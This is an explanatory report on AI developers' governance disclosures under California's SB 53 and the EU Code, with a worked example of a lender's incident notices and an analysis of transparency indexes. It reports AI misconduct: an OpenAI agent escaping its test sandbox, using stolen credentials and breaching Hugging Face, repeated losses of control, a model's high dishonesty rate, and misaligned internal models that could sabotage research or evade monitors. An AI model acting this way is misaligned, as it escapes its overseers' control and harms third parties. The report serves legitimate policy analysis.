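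The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and this part of the law doesn't require it to send the full text to the state. The five-year rule presumably preserves the text for a later investigation. A larger problem is that the redaction rules only apply to information the developer wrote down. A company that writes five detailed pages about its security and removes a paragraph has to justify the removal, while one that covers its security in a single general sentence has nothing to redact or explain. A document without redactions therefore isn't necessarily more open than one with them.

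The EU Code requires more disclosure to the regulator but less to the public. The Future of Life Institute explains that signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, along with anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The European Commission doesn't ask them to mark what they removed. A developer that wants to be trusted could follow the stricter part of each approach by sending the regulator the full text and marking every removal in the public version.

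A regulator may share information that was disclosed only to it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only staff with a specific need to know can see the summaries of risks from internal use. But the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

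The California Legislature keeps these reports from the public because they could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That reason is convincing during an incident but less so five years later, and the exemption has no end date.

### Models that developers use internally

Outsiders know very little about how AI companies use their own models. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures for any model whose work shapes a company's AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. They include models that customers can also use, because the risk comes from the work the model does for the company. A misaligned model with this kind of access could distort safety research, put security flaws in the company's code or corrupt the training data for later models.

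| | What developers should disclose | Benefits | Risks | Ways to reduce the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on tests of AI research and coding; how much of the company's internal AI use runs on them | Outsiders can estimate the danger and see how fast AI research is speeding up | Reveals research plans; rivals may speed up in response; testing takes time and money | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish relative figures; test at each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
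| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without a person steering them; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Shows where a mistake or sabotage could do most damage | Reveals working methods; weak oversight may attract criticism | Publish the types of task and give trusted third parties the details |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and of how well people can monitor the model | Reassures outsiders; experts can find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or the model itself, get around the controls; reveals poor results | Publish a general or redacted account and send the details through secure channels |
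| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; who has access; how it reviews its practices | Shows whether the company manages the risk and who could abuse the models | Reveals weak processes; may discourage staff from looking for problems; companies may excuse themselves by pointing to weaker rivals | Publish a summary and let third parties review the rest in confidence |

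Safeguards are the hardest category to decide on. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which developers can generally describe without revealing specific weaknesses, from the systems that catch violations, which someone could use published details to evade. Giving experts access to these systems can still improve them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

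If a company won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues suggest it start with four items: the worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that human experts review. For the last item, a developer could write: "Last quarter, AI wrote 4,000 changes to our training code. Our engineers reviewed 2,800 of them before we used them, and software checked the rest." This wouldn't help readers copy or attack the model, but they could ask why engineers didn't review the other 1,200.

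Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever a company's internal use of its models changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They prefer a separate report to a section in the system card, since a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it. A large developer could save effort by publishing a redacted version of the summary it already sends to California.

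The proposal has two main weaknesses. Outsiders can't easily check such a report, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. And until the risks are clearer, the proposal lets companies, including those with the most to hide, decide which details go to the public and which to regulators.

The proposed confidential reviews could help, because a company may be more open with a reviewer who won't embarrass it. But if every bad finding stays confidential, the public will only hear good news. A fair compromise would be for the reviewer to publish how many serious weaknesses it found and how many the company has fixed, without describing them.

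### Why governance facts seldom need secrecy

Most of the risks that Charnock and colleagues find in governance disclosure concern reputation and incentives. None of the three in the table involves helping someone steal a model, copy it or get past its safeguards. Someone who learns that Larkfield's chief risk officer can suspend the scoring model is no closer to getting a fraudulent loan. A rival lender could copy the arrangement, but that wouldn't harm Larkfield.

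Some governance facts are useful only if people know them. Applicants can't use a complaints procedure they've never heard of, and a loan officer who notices a problem with the model needs to know who can switch it off. Companies also publish such facts without obvious harm. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test its Claude Mythos Preview model for misalignment before most staff could use it, and OpenAI has published its policy on how employees can raise concerns.

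The most serious objection to publishing reviews is that staff may stop looking for problems if they have to publish whatever they find. A company can reduce this risk by publishing its process and the results of completed reviews, while keeping early drafts and discussions private. It shouldn't withhold the name of the committee that receives the reviews, because publishing the name has no effect on how hard staff look for problems.

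There are exceptions:

- **People at risk.** A company shouldn't name a whistleblower, or a junior engineer who could face threats. A job title is usually enough, even for an executive.
- **Access to valuable systems.** A list of the 12 people who can copy a model's weights would tell a thief whom to bribe. The company can publish the number and how it vets them.
- **Triggers that someone could avoid.** If staff review only loans above $5,000, a fraudster will ask for $4,900. Larkfield can safely publish its 5% limit on disagreements about refusals, because no applicant controls that figure.
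- **Open investigations.** A company can wait to explain whom it suspects, but it can still confirm that it is investigating and who is in charge.

An impostor might phone Larkfield's IT team, claim to be the chief risk officer and order them to switch off the fraud tool. Larkfield should have staff call back on a known number before acting, since a determined impostor could find out her job title anyway.

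### Larkfield's incident in three versions

In March 2026, a software fault gave 212 of Larkfield's applicants a score of zero. Larkfield writes about it for three readers. This is the public notice on its website:

> **Software fault on March 10 and 11 (published March 20, 2026).** Our software refused all 212 people who applied for a loan on these two days. An update had stopped sending their income figures to our scoring model, so everyone scored zero. Our rules require us to test updates first, but we did not test this one. Our daily report showed the problem on March 11, but nobody read it. We found the fault on March 12, when a loan officer asked why she had no applications to read. Loan officers have now read all 212 applications and approved 131. From today, automatic refusals stop after ten scores of zero in a row. We have left out the details of a security weakness in the update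 because other lenders have not fixed it yet. We will publish the details by April 30. Anyone who applied on those days and has not had a letter from us can call 303-555-0142.

The letter to an affected customer covers her own case:

> We refused your loan application of March 10 because a mistake in our software left out your income. We are sorry. A loan officer has now read your application and approved the $6,000 you asked for. You do not need to apply again, and the offer is open until April 20. If you borrowed elsewhere after we refused you and are paying more than we would have charged, we will pay the difference once you send us the agreement.

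The 81 people whom loan officers refused get a different letter, with the reason for the new decision and the route of appeal.

Larkfield also sends a report to the state attorney general's office, which in this example it does voluntarily:

> **Incident report, March 20, 2026.** At 6:10 p.m. on March 9, our IT team installed version 6.2 of our application software without the required test. Attachment A names the supplier and the manager who approved the update. The update also lets an applicant change the income figure after we have checked it. Attachment B explains how. We removed the update at 9:40 a.m. on March 12. We have compared the income figures in 150 of the 212 applications with bank statements and found no changes. We will finish the other 62 by March 27 and report the result. Attachment C lists all 212 applications, with the original score, the new decision, and the applicant's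 age and length of credit history.

The attorney general's office needs the list of 212 people's ages and loan decisions to check whether the new decisions were fair to different groups. The public notice can't include the list, because it could identify some of them. The notice also leaves out the manager's name, because readers need to know that Larkfield broke its testing rule but not which employee was responsible.

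Larkfield's lawyers might also want to move the sentences about the skipped test and the unread report into the confidential version, and could fairly argue that both would help someone who sued. But neither sentence contains personal data or would help an attacker. Without them, readers would think that the software alone was to blame and would have no reason to ask next year whether Larkfield now tests its updates.

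The description of the security weakness is the only part of the public notice that Larkfield has postponed. If other lenders still haven't fixed the weakness by April 30, Larkfield should say so on the same page and set a new publication date.

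## Keeping published commitments accurate

In its public notice, Larkfield promises details of the security weakness by April 30. If it publishes nothing by then, it will have broken that promise even though no one has changed the page. Statements about routine work can also become false without being edited. For example, "Every quarter, loan officers recheck a random sample of 200 of these refusals" becomes false the first time they are too busy to do it.

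### How a published commitment becomes a duty

The California Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to publish its safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. Under section 22757.15, failing to follow the framework is a violation even if nobody is harmed and no other law required the promise. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that notices a breach has to persuade that office to act.

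SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban also covers statements outside the framework, such as those in a blog post or a voluntary policy. So even if a company leaves a promise out of its framework to avoid being bound by it, it can't mislead people about whether it is keeping that promise.

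A state can treat a false safety claim as deception under consumer law, which covers many companies that SB 53 doesn't. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

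A small deployer could face a similar complaint. Suppose that in January Dana Ruiz stops comparing her own rankings with the tool's but leaves the promise to do so on Pinecroft's page. An applicant who trusted the ranking because of that promise could fairly call it misleading, even though it was true when Dana wrote it.

### A routine for keeping documents up to date

Each document needs one owner, identified by job title, who can correct it without waiting for a committee. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists seven people or groups that may propose an update, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel, and puts the legal department in charge of the process. This is a good way to collect proposals, but outsiders can't tell who is responsible for noticing that a sentence is out of date.

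A yearly review is too infrequent on its own, so the owner also needs a list of events that trigger an earlier one. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI's examples are further training that changes what a model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI's yearly review also considers incidents at other companies.

Larkfield's list could look like this:

| Event | What the owner checks |
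|---|---|
| Tarn releases a new version of the model | The version, test results and limitations in the register entry |
| The credit committee moves a cut-off | The governance statement, the register entry and the explanation sent with refusals |
| The chief risk officer leaves or loses a power | Who can suspend the model, and the contact details |
| Staff miss a promised check | The sentence that promises it, and any figures based on it |
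| Something goes wrong | Every description of the part that failed, as well as the incident notice |
| A promised date arrives | Whether Larkfield has published what it promised |

Every change of substance should go into a dated log with the old practice, the new one, the reason and the person who approved it. For example:

> **January 11, 2027.** We now recheck 100 automatic refusals each quarter. Until December we rechecked 200. Two loan officers have left and we have not replaced them. The chief risk officer approved this change. The previous version of this page is still online.

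A consumer group could work out how much the change widens the estimate of wrong refusals. If loan officers would still approve 3% of the refusals they recheck, the plausible range would be about 80 to 280 a year, compared with 110 to 250 before. The group could then ask when Larkfield will hire someone.

The log should also separate changes from corrections. If loan officers had only ever rechecked 100 refusals a quarter, the old figure was wrong, and anyone who relied on it needs to know that.

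Old versions should stay online because readers may need to know what the company promised on the day it made a decision. Removing them may not hide them, since others can keep copies. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of the web page for OpenAI's framework. On September 4 it recorded that OpenAI had replaced a reference to an article on the Hugging Face incident with a reference to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The edit was minor, but the copies let an outsider date it to within two days.

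The last part of the routine is a check before each release. Someone other than the author goes through the published documents, lists every promise that applies, and asks for the evidence. Here is part of the list for version 5 of Tarn's model:

| Commitment | Evidence | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Report results for people with short credit histories | 73 of every 100 pairs correct | Yes |
| Rank at least 75 of every 100 pairs correctly | 81 overall, but 73 for short histories | No. Priya Nair must approve an exception and explain it. |
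| Tell lenders before changing the model | A draft letter | No. Nobody has sent it. |
| Give a contact address | A test message bounced | No |

If a promised item isn't ready, the developer can finish it, delay the release, or change the commitment before the release and explain why. It should not release the model and then say that the commitment meant something else.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

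Critics accused OpenAI of doing roughly that in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, claimed that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place before release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

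The dispute is over whether a High rating alone required the safeguards for internal use. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers could think the rating was enough. The company had meant to require the safeguards only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't required.

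There is some support for calling the wording unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High cyber rating would trigger for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". That reading, published long before the dispute, is still closer to the Midas Project's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents in February and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

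OpenAI's interpretation also depends on assessing long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no robust way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Because experts were involved, this doesn't prove that the model could have managed alone, but it makes OpenAI's assumption harder to accept.

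The company also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated a lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

On balance, the available evidence favours the Midas Project. If its interpretation is right, OpenAI's card is also strong evidence of a breach. According to the card, OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough for a formal report on safeguards. A court might still give weight to the ambiguity, and to OpenAI having disclosed it on the day it published the card.

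The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding has settled the matter. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in later versions of the framework. OpenAI knew about the problem when it wrote the card, so it could have amended the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 as its official framework under SB 53. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them the framework's risk tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards didn't mention the tiers.

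Forlini describes the framework as promising a tier in each of four categories and set safeguards for each tier. The text promises less. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doesn't list safeguards by tier. The other relevant clauses help both sides:

| OpenAI's wording | How it helps the Midas Project | How it helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Tiers can't have been impracticable for cyber risk, since OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" under its other framework | The phrase leaves the choice to OpenAI |
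| Before accepting the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | It is hard to see how OpenAI could do this without deciding which tier a model is in | The clause doesn't promise to publish the answer |
| It publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | A reader would expect the result to be among the details | "Details" could mean test results without a tier |
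| "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for cyber, CBRN and loss of control | The sentence has no exception, and the Midas Project found no loss-of-control assessment | OpenAI could argue that its alignment tests are part of the estimate |

OpenAI never clearly promised to publish tiers, so the claim about them is weaker than it first appears. The claim about loss of control is stronger. A large developer's transparency report has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, so if OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra, it had to publish a summary. If it made no such assessment, it failed to do something its framework describes as current practice.

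OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular laws. This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, since readers can work out that "Critical" roughly means Tier 3. It is inadequate for loss of control, which isn't a category in the Preparedness Framework. The framework covers AI self-improvement, and the Astra card has alignment results, but readers have to guess which of these OpenAI counts as its loss-of-control assessment.

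A developer could avoid this argument by including four lines in each system card. For a hypothetical model, they might read: "Cyber offence: Tier 2. CBRN: Tier 1. Loss of control: Tier 1, on a provisional scale, for the reasons on page 40. Harmful manipulation: we have no tiers yet and rely on monitoring after release." If the developer decided that a tier was impracticable, it could say so instead and explain why.

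### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The case arose from a July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

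Bonta's office opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as it announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The resulting lawsuit is largely about the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet accepted:

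| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What OpenAI did, according to the state |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
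| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and experimenting |

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

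On the complaint's first page, the state relies on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger the public at large. It does not cite SB 53 there. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unfair practice. The older laws probably suit Bonta better as a starting point because he wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

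OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. These steps may count in OpenAI's favour if a judge has to decide what it should change, but they don't rebut the accusation that its earlier statements were misleading.

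Those earlier statements could help either side. In February, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its internal monitoring couldn't prevent harm. Its lawyers could cite this to show that the company was open about the limits, and the state could cite it to show that the company knew about them. The May framework, by contrast, states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," where egress means outgoing connections. This may have accurately described the default settings, but few readers would have guessed from it that agents could reach the internet and attack another company two months later.

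The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on November 22. The case is still at an early stage, and the judge has not yet decided whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive or whether its testing was a public nuisance.

### Late and missing documents at other companies

Other developers have also missed their own deadlines or released models before publishing the matching documents. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the fullest account. Its publisher, the Midas Project, is a party to the disputes, but the account includes dates and figures that readers can check.

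xAI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. Its February 2025 draft was mostly placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August, six months late. That version barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

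Gallagher answers that a model acting by itself on a computer may be more dangerous if it is dishonest, which seems right. Even if xAI's exception was sensible, it should have been in the framework a week earlier. SB 53 was not yet in force, and Gallagher reports no penalty.

In the other case, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems, on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, it first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and had judged from them that the update could go ahead.

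Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google's statements don't confirm this. Google may also have kept the quoted promise, which was to carry out evaluations, not to publish them. Publication under SB 53 depends on whether the update was a new or "substantially modified" model, which developers decide using criteria in their own frameworks. Google could have settled the matter on launch day by publishing a page that named the underlying model and the tests Google had repeated.

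### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a company can get into trouble for breaking a promise, its lawyers may advise it not to make one. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* applies this worry to the law's ban on false statements, arguing that developers will find it safer not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill records that lawmakers added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which addresses part of the problem.

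The strongest evidence for the worry is that both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and says the compliance framework sets risk tiers without binding safeguards for them. OpenAI's legal framework followed in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", so the more ambitious commitments are now mostly in the voluntary document.

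However, much of the vague wording is older than SB 53. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concludes that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice for reducing risk. OpenAI wrote that framework months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so fear of fines under the law can't explain its wording.

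Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause doesn't fit the worry well either. The promise was part of a voluntary policy that Holden Karnofsky helped design. He explained that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger would have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. The pressure came from keeping a promise that rivals hadn't made, and it would have existed even without SB 53.

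Legal duties have also led developers to add subjects to their frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its 2026 document, which it wrote partly to satisfy the EU Code. The commitment is still thin, but readers at least know that the company has no finished method.

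So far, enforcement seems to have changed where companies put their promises more than how many they make. This judgement is tentative because it rests on two companies and less than a year under the law. Promises moved to a voluntary policy are still harder to enforce, because the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its legal framework, whereas SB 53 mainly punishes lying about a voluntary policy.

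SB 53 sets no minimum for the commitments in a framework, so Gallagher wants an independent body to write standards, as one does for American company accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

Ball's argument is convincing for tests and thresholds, but much less so for governance. Lawmakers could require every framework to give the job title of the person who approves a release, and every system card to report a result for each of the framework's risk categories or explain why there is none. Neither rule would go out of date when the next model appeared.

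## Judging a disclosure from outside

The Midas Project built its complaints about OpenAI largely on documents that anyone can read. Most readers have less time, but they can judge a disclosure by asking three questions about each item they need:

1. Is it there?
2. Is it specific enough for someone to prove it wrong?
3. Has anyone independent checked it?

It's best to list the items to look for before opening the document, based on the decision the reader has to make. Someone who opens a 60-page report without a list will tend to notice whatever the author chose to emphasise. A reader can often find out in minutes whether an item is there, but finding out who checked it may mean searching other documents. If an item fails one question, there's no need to ask the next.

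Here is how some items in Larkfield's published documents would do:

| Item | Is it there? | Could someone prove it wrong? | Has anyone independent checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend the scoring model | Yes, the chief risk officer | Yes, a former employee could | No |
| How many applications the software refuses | Yes, 6,000 last year | Yes, from Larkfield's records | No |
| How many refusals were wrong | Yes, 24 of the 800 rechecked | Yes, by rereading the 800 files | No. The loan officers work for Larkfield. |
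| Accuracy for people with short credit histories | Yes, 68 of every 100 pairs | Yes, by repeating the test | No. Tarn tested its own model. |
| Whether staff test software updates | Yes, the rules require it | Yes. The fault in March showed that staff had skipped a test. | No |
| Whether refusals differ by ethnic group | No | | |

Larkfield's statements are specific, but readers have to take its word for all five.

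### Is the item there?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since October 2023. For the latest, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point:

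- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company deals with misuse, incidents and complaints.

Seven of the companies wrote their own reports, addressing each indicator. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, and had an AI agent search for the same information too. People had to discard the agent's irrelevant results, but on average it found something useful that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed something they had found on eight. An ordinary reader who can't find an item after half an hour should therefore ask the company before concluding that it hasn't published it.

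Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. They then sent every company its draft scores, with reasons, and gave it a week to send a first reply. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the final scores were 9.71 points higher on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage.

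A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because those companies used their reports to publish information that outsiders could not have found. Secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report.

The average score was just under 41, which the researchers' summary rounds down to 40. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the risks at release.

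Most of the 100 indicators concern technical transparency, so a reader interested in governance will learn more from individual indicators than from the total score. Three new indicators cover accountability: whether anyone reviews a model before deployment, whether the company has a whistleblower policy, and what it has promised governments. Seven companies disclosed the levels of risk at which they would act. Only IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how they organise the teams that build and release their main model.

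Some points are also worth less to a reader than others. A developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. This is fair to the developer, but a customer who needs the figure still doesn't have it. The researchers score what companies disclose and don't inspect the companies, so a false answer could earn a point too. SaferAI's scores of safety frameworks and the survey of 2,972 companies have the same limitation.

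### How far disclosure really fell

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in the 2024 edition to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were not in the 2024 edition, and in 2025 they averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

A fairer comparison uses only companies that appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues give both scores, or one score and the change, for eight of them:

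| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the eight | 53 | 47 | −6 |

AI21 Labs also appears in both editions, and its score fell slightly. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but their table gives different scores, and only those in the table fit the overall average.

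The eight companies' scores fell by six points on average, about a third of the headline drop. Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

Some of the new indicators are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

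The strongest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs had reported the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but later gave no figure. Meta had described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Changes in scoring can't explain these cases, but a few examples can't show how common the problem is.

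Disclosure by the established companies probably fell somewhat in 2025, but by much less than 17 points. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, before SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect, so they are a poor guide to which companies disclose most today.

### Whether scoring changes what companies publish

The researchers used only information that was already public for the 2023 edition. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and every company that was also in the 2023 edition published something new. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha got about half of their points from new information.

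This is good evidence that companies will disclose more if someone asks them direct questions and publishes the answers. The companies put the information in reports written for the index, so they probably weren't about to publish all of it anyway. But some of the new answers were easy to give. Several companies, for example, clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. The 14 had agreed to take part, and companies that refused might not have responded to the same pressure.

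The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven wrote reports. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. They seem to want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give developers a stronger reason to be open, since a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. A customer who asks the same questions before signing a contract may therefore get more answers than a researcher.

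### Could someone prove the statement wrong?

A company can answer every question on a form without telling the reader much. The GovAI Coalition, the group of governments behind the AI FactSheet, mostly checks whether suppliers have completed it. (The coalition is separate from the research centre GovAI.) In an April 2026 study, Kuehnert and colleagues also looked at whether buyers could use the answers.

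The researchers interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine of them, including chief executives and a marketing lead, worked for suppliers. The other ten worked for public agencies in areas such as procurement, privacy and IT. Two of the researchers also looked for common patterns in the 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, some of which weren't public.

Here are some of the suppliers' answers, with questions a buyer could ask in reply:

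| Supplier's answer | What is missing | What a buyer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The training data were "collected with proprietary methods" | Any description of the data | Which places and years do the records come from? |
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | The test, and what counted as accurate | How many questions did you use, and who marked the answers? |
| A "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether the reports were correct | How many errors did staff find in the faster reports? |
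| The supplier manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" | Who reviews what | How often does the reviewer change the result? |
| Poor results "totally depend on the use case" | Any example of a poor result | Which of your customers has had the most trouble, and why? |

The 90% figure could describe nine correct answers to ten easy questions or 900 correct answers to 1,000 difficult ones. A city that measured 70% in its own trial couldn't show that the supplier was wrong, because the supplier could reply that its test was different. To interpret any test result, a reader needs to know what data the company used and what it measured. None of the results in the 39 FactSheets came from publicly available test data, so no buyer could repeat a test.

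A reader can judge a sentence by imagining a day inside the company, with access to all its records, and asking what evidence would show that the sentence is false. They could check "loan officers recheck 200 refusals a quarter" by counting the files, but they would have nothing to look for to test a supplier's claim that its tool can "revolutionize government operations".

Kuehnert and colleagues found several reasons for the vague answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable list, so many suppliers treat them as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Suppliers also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what data that model was trained on.

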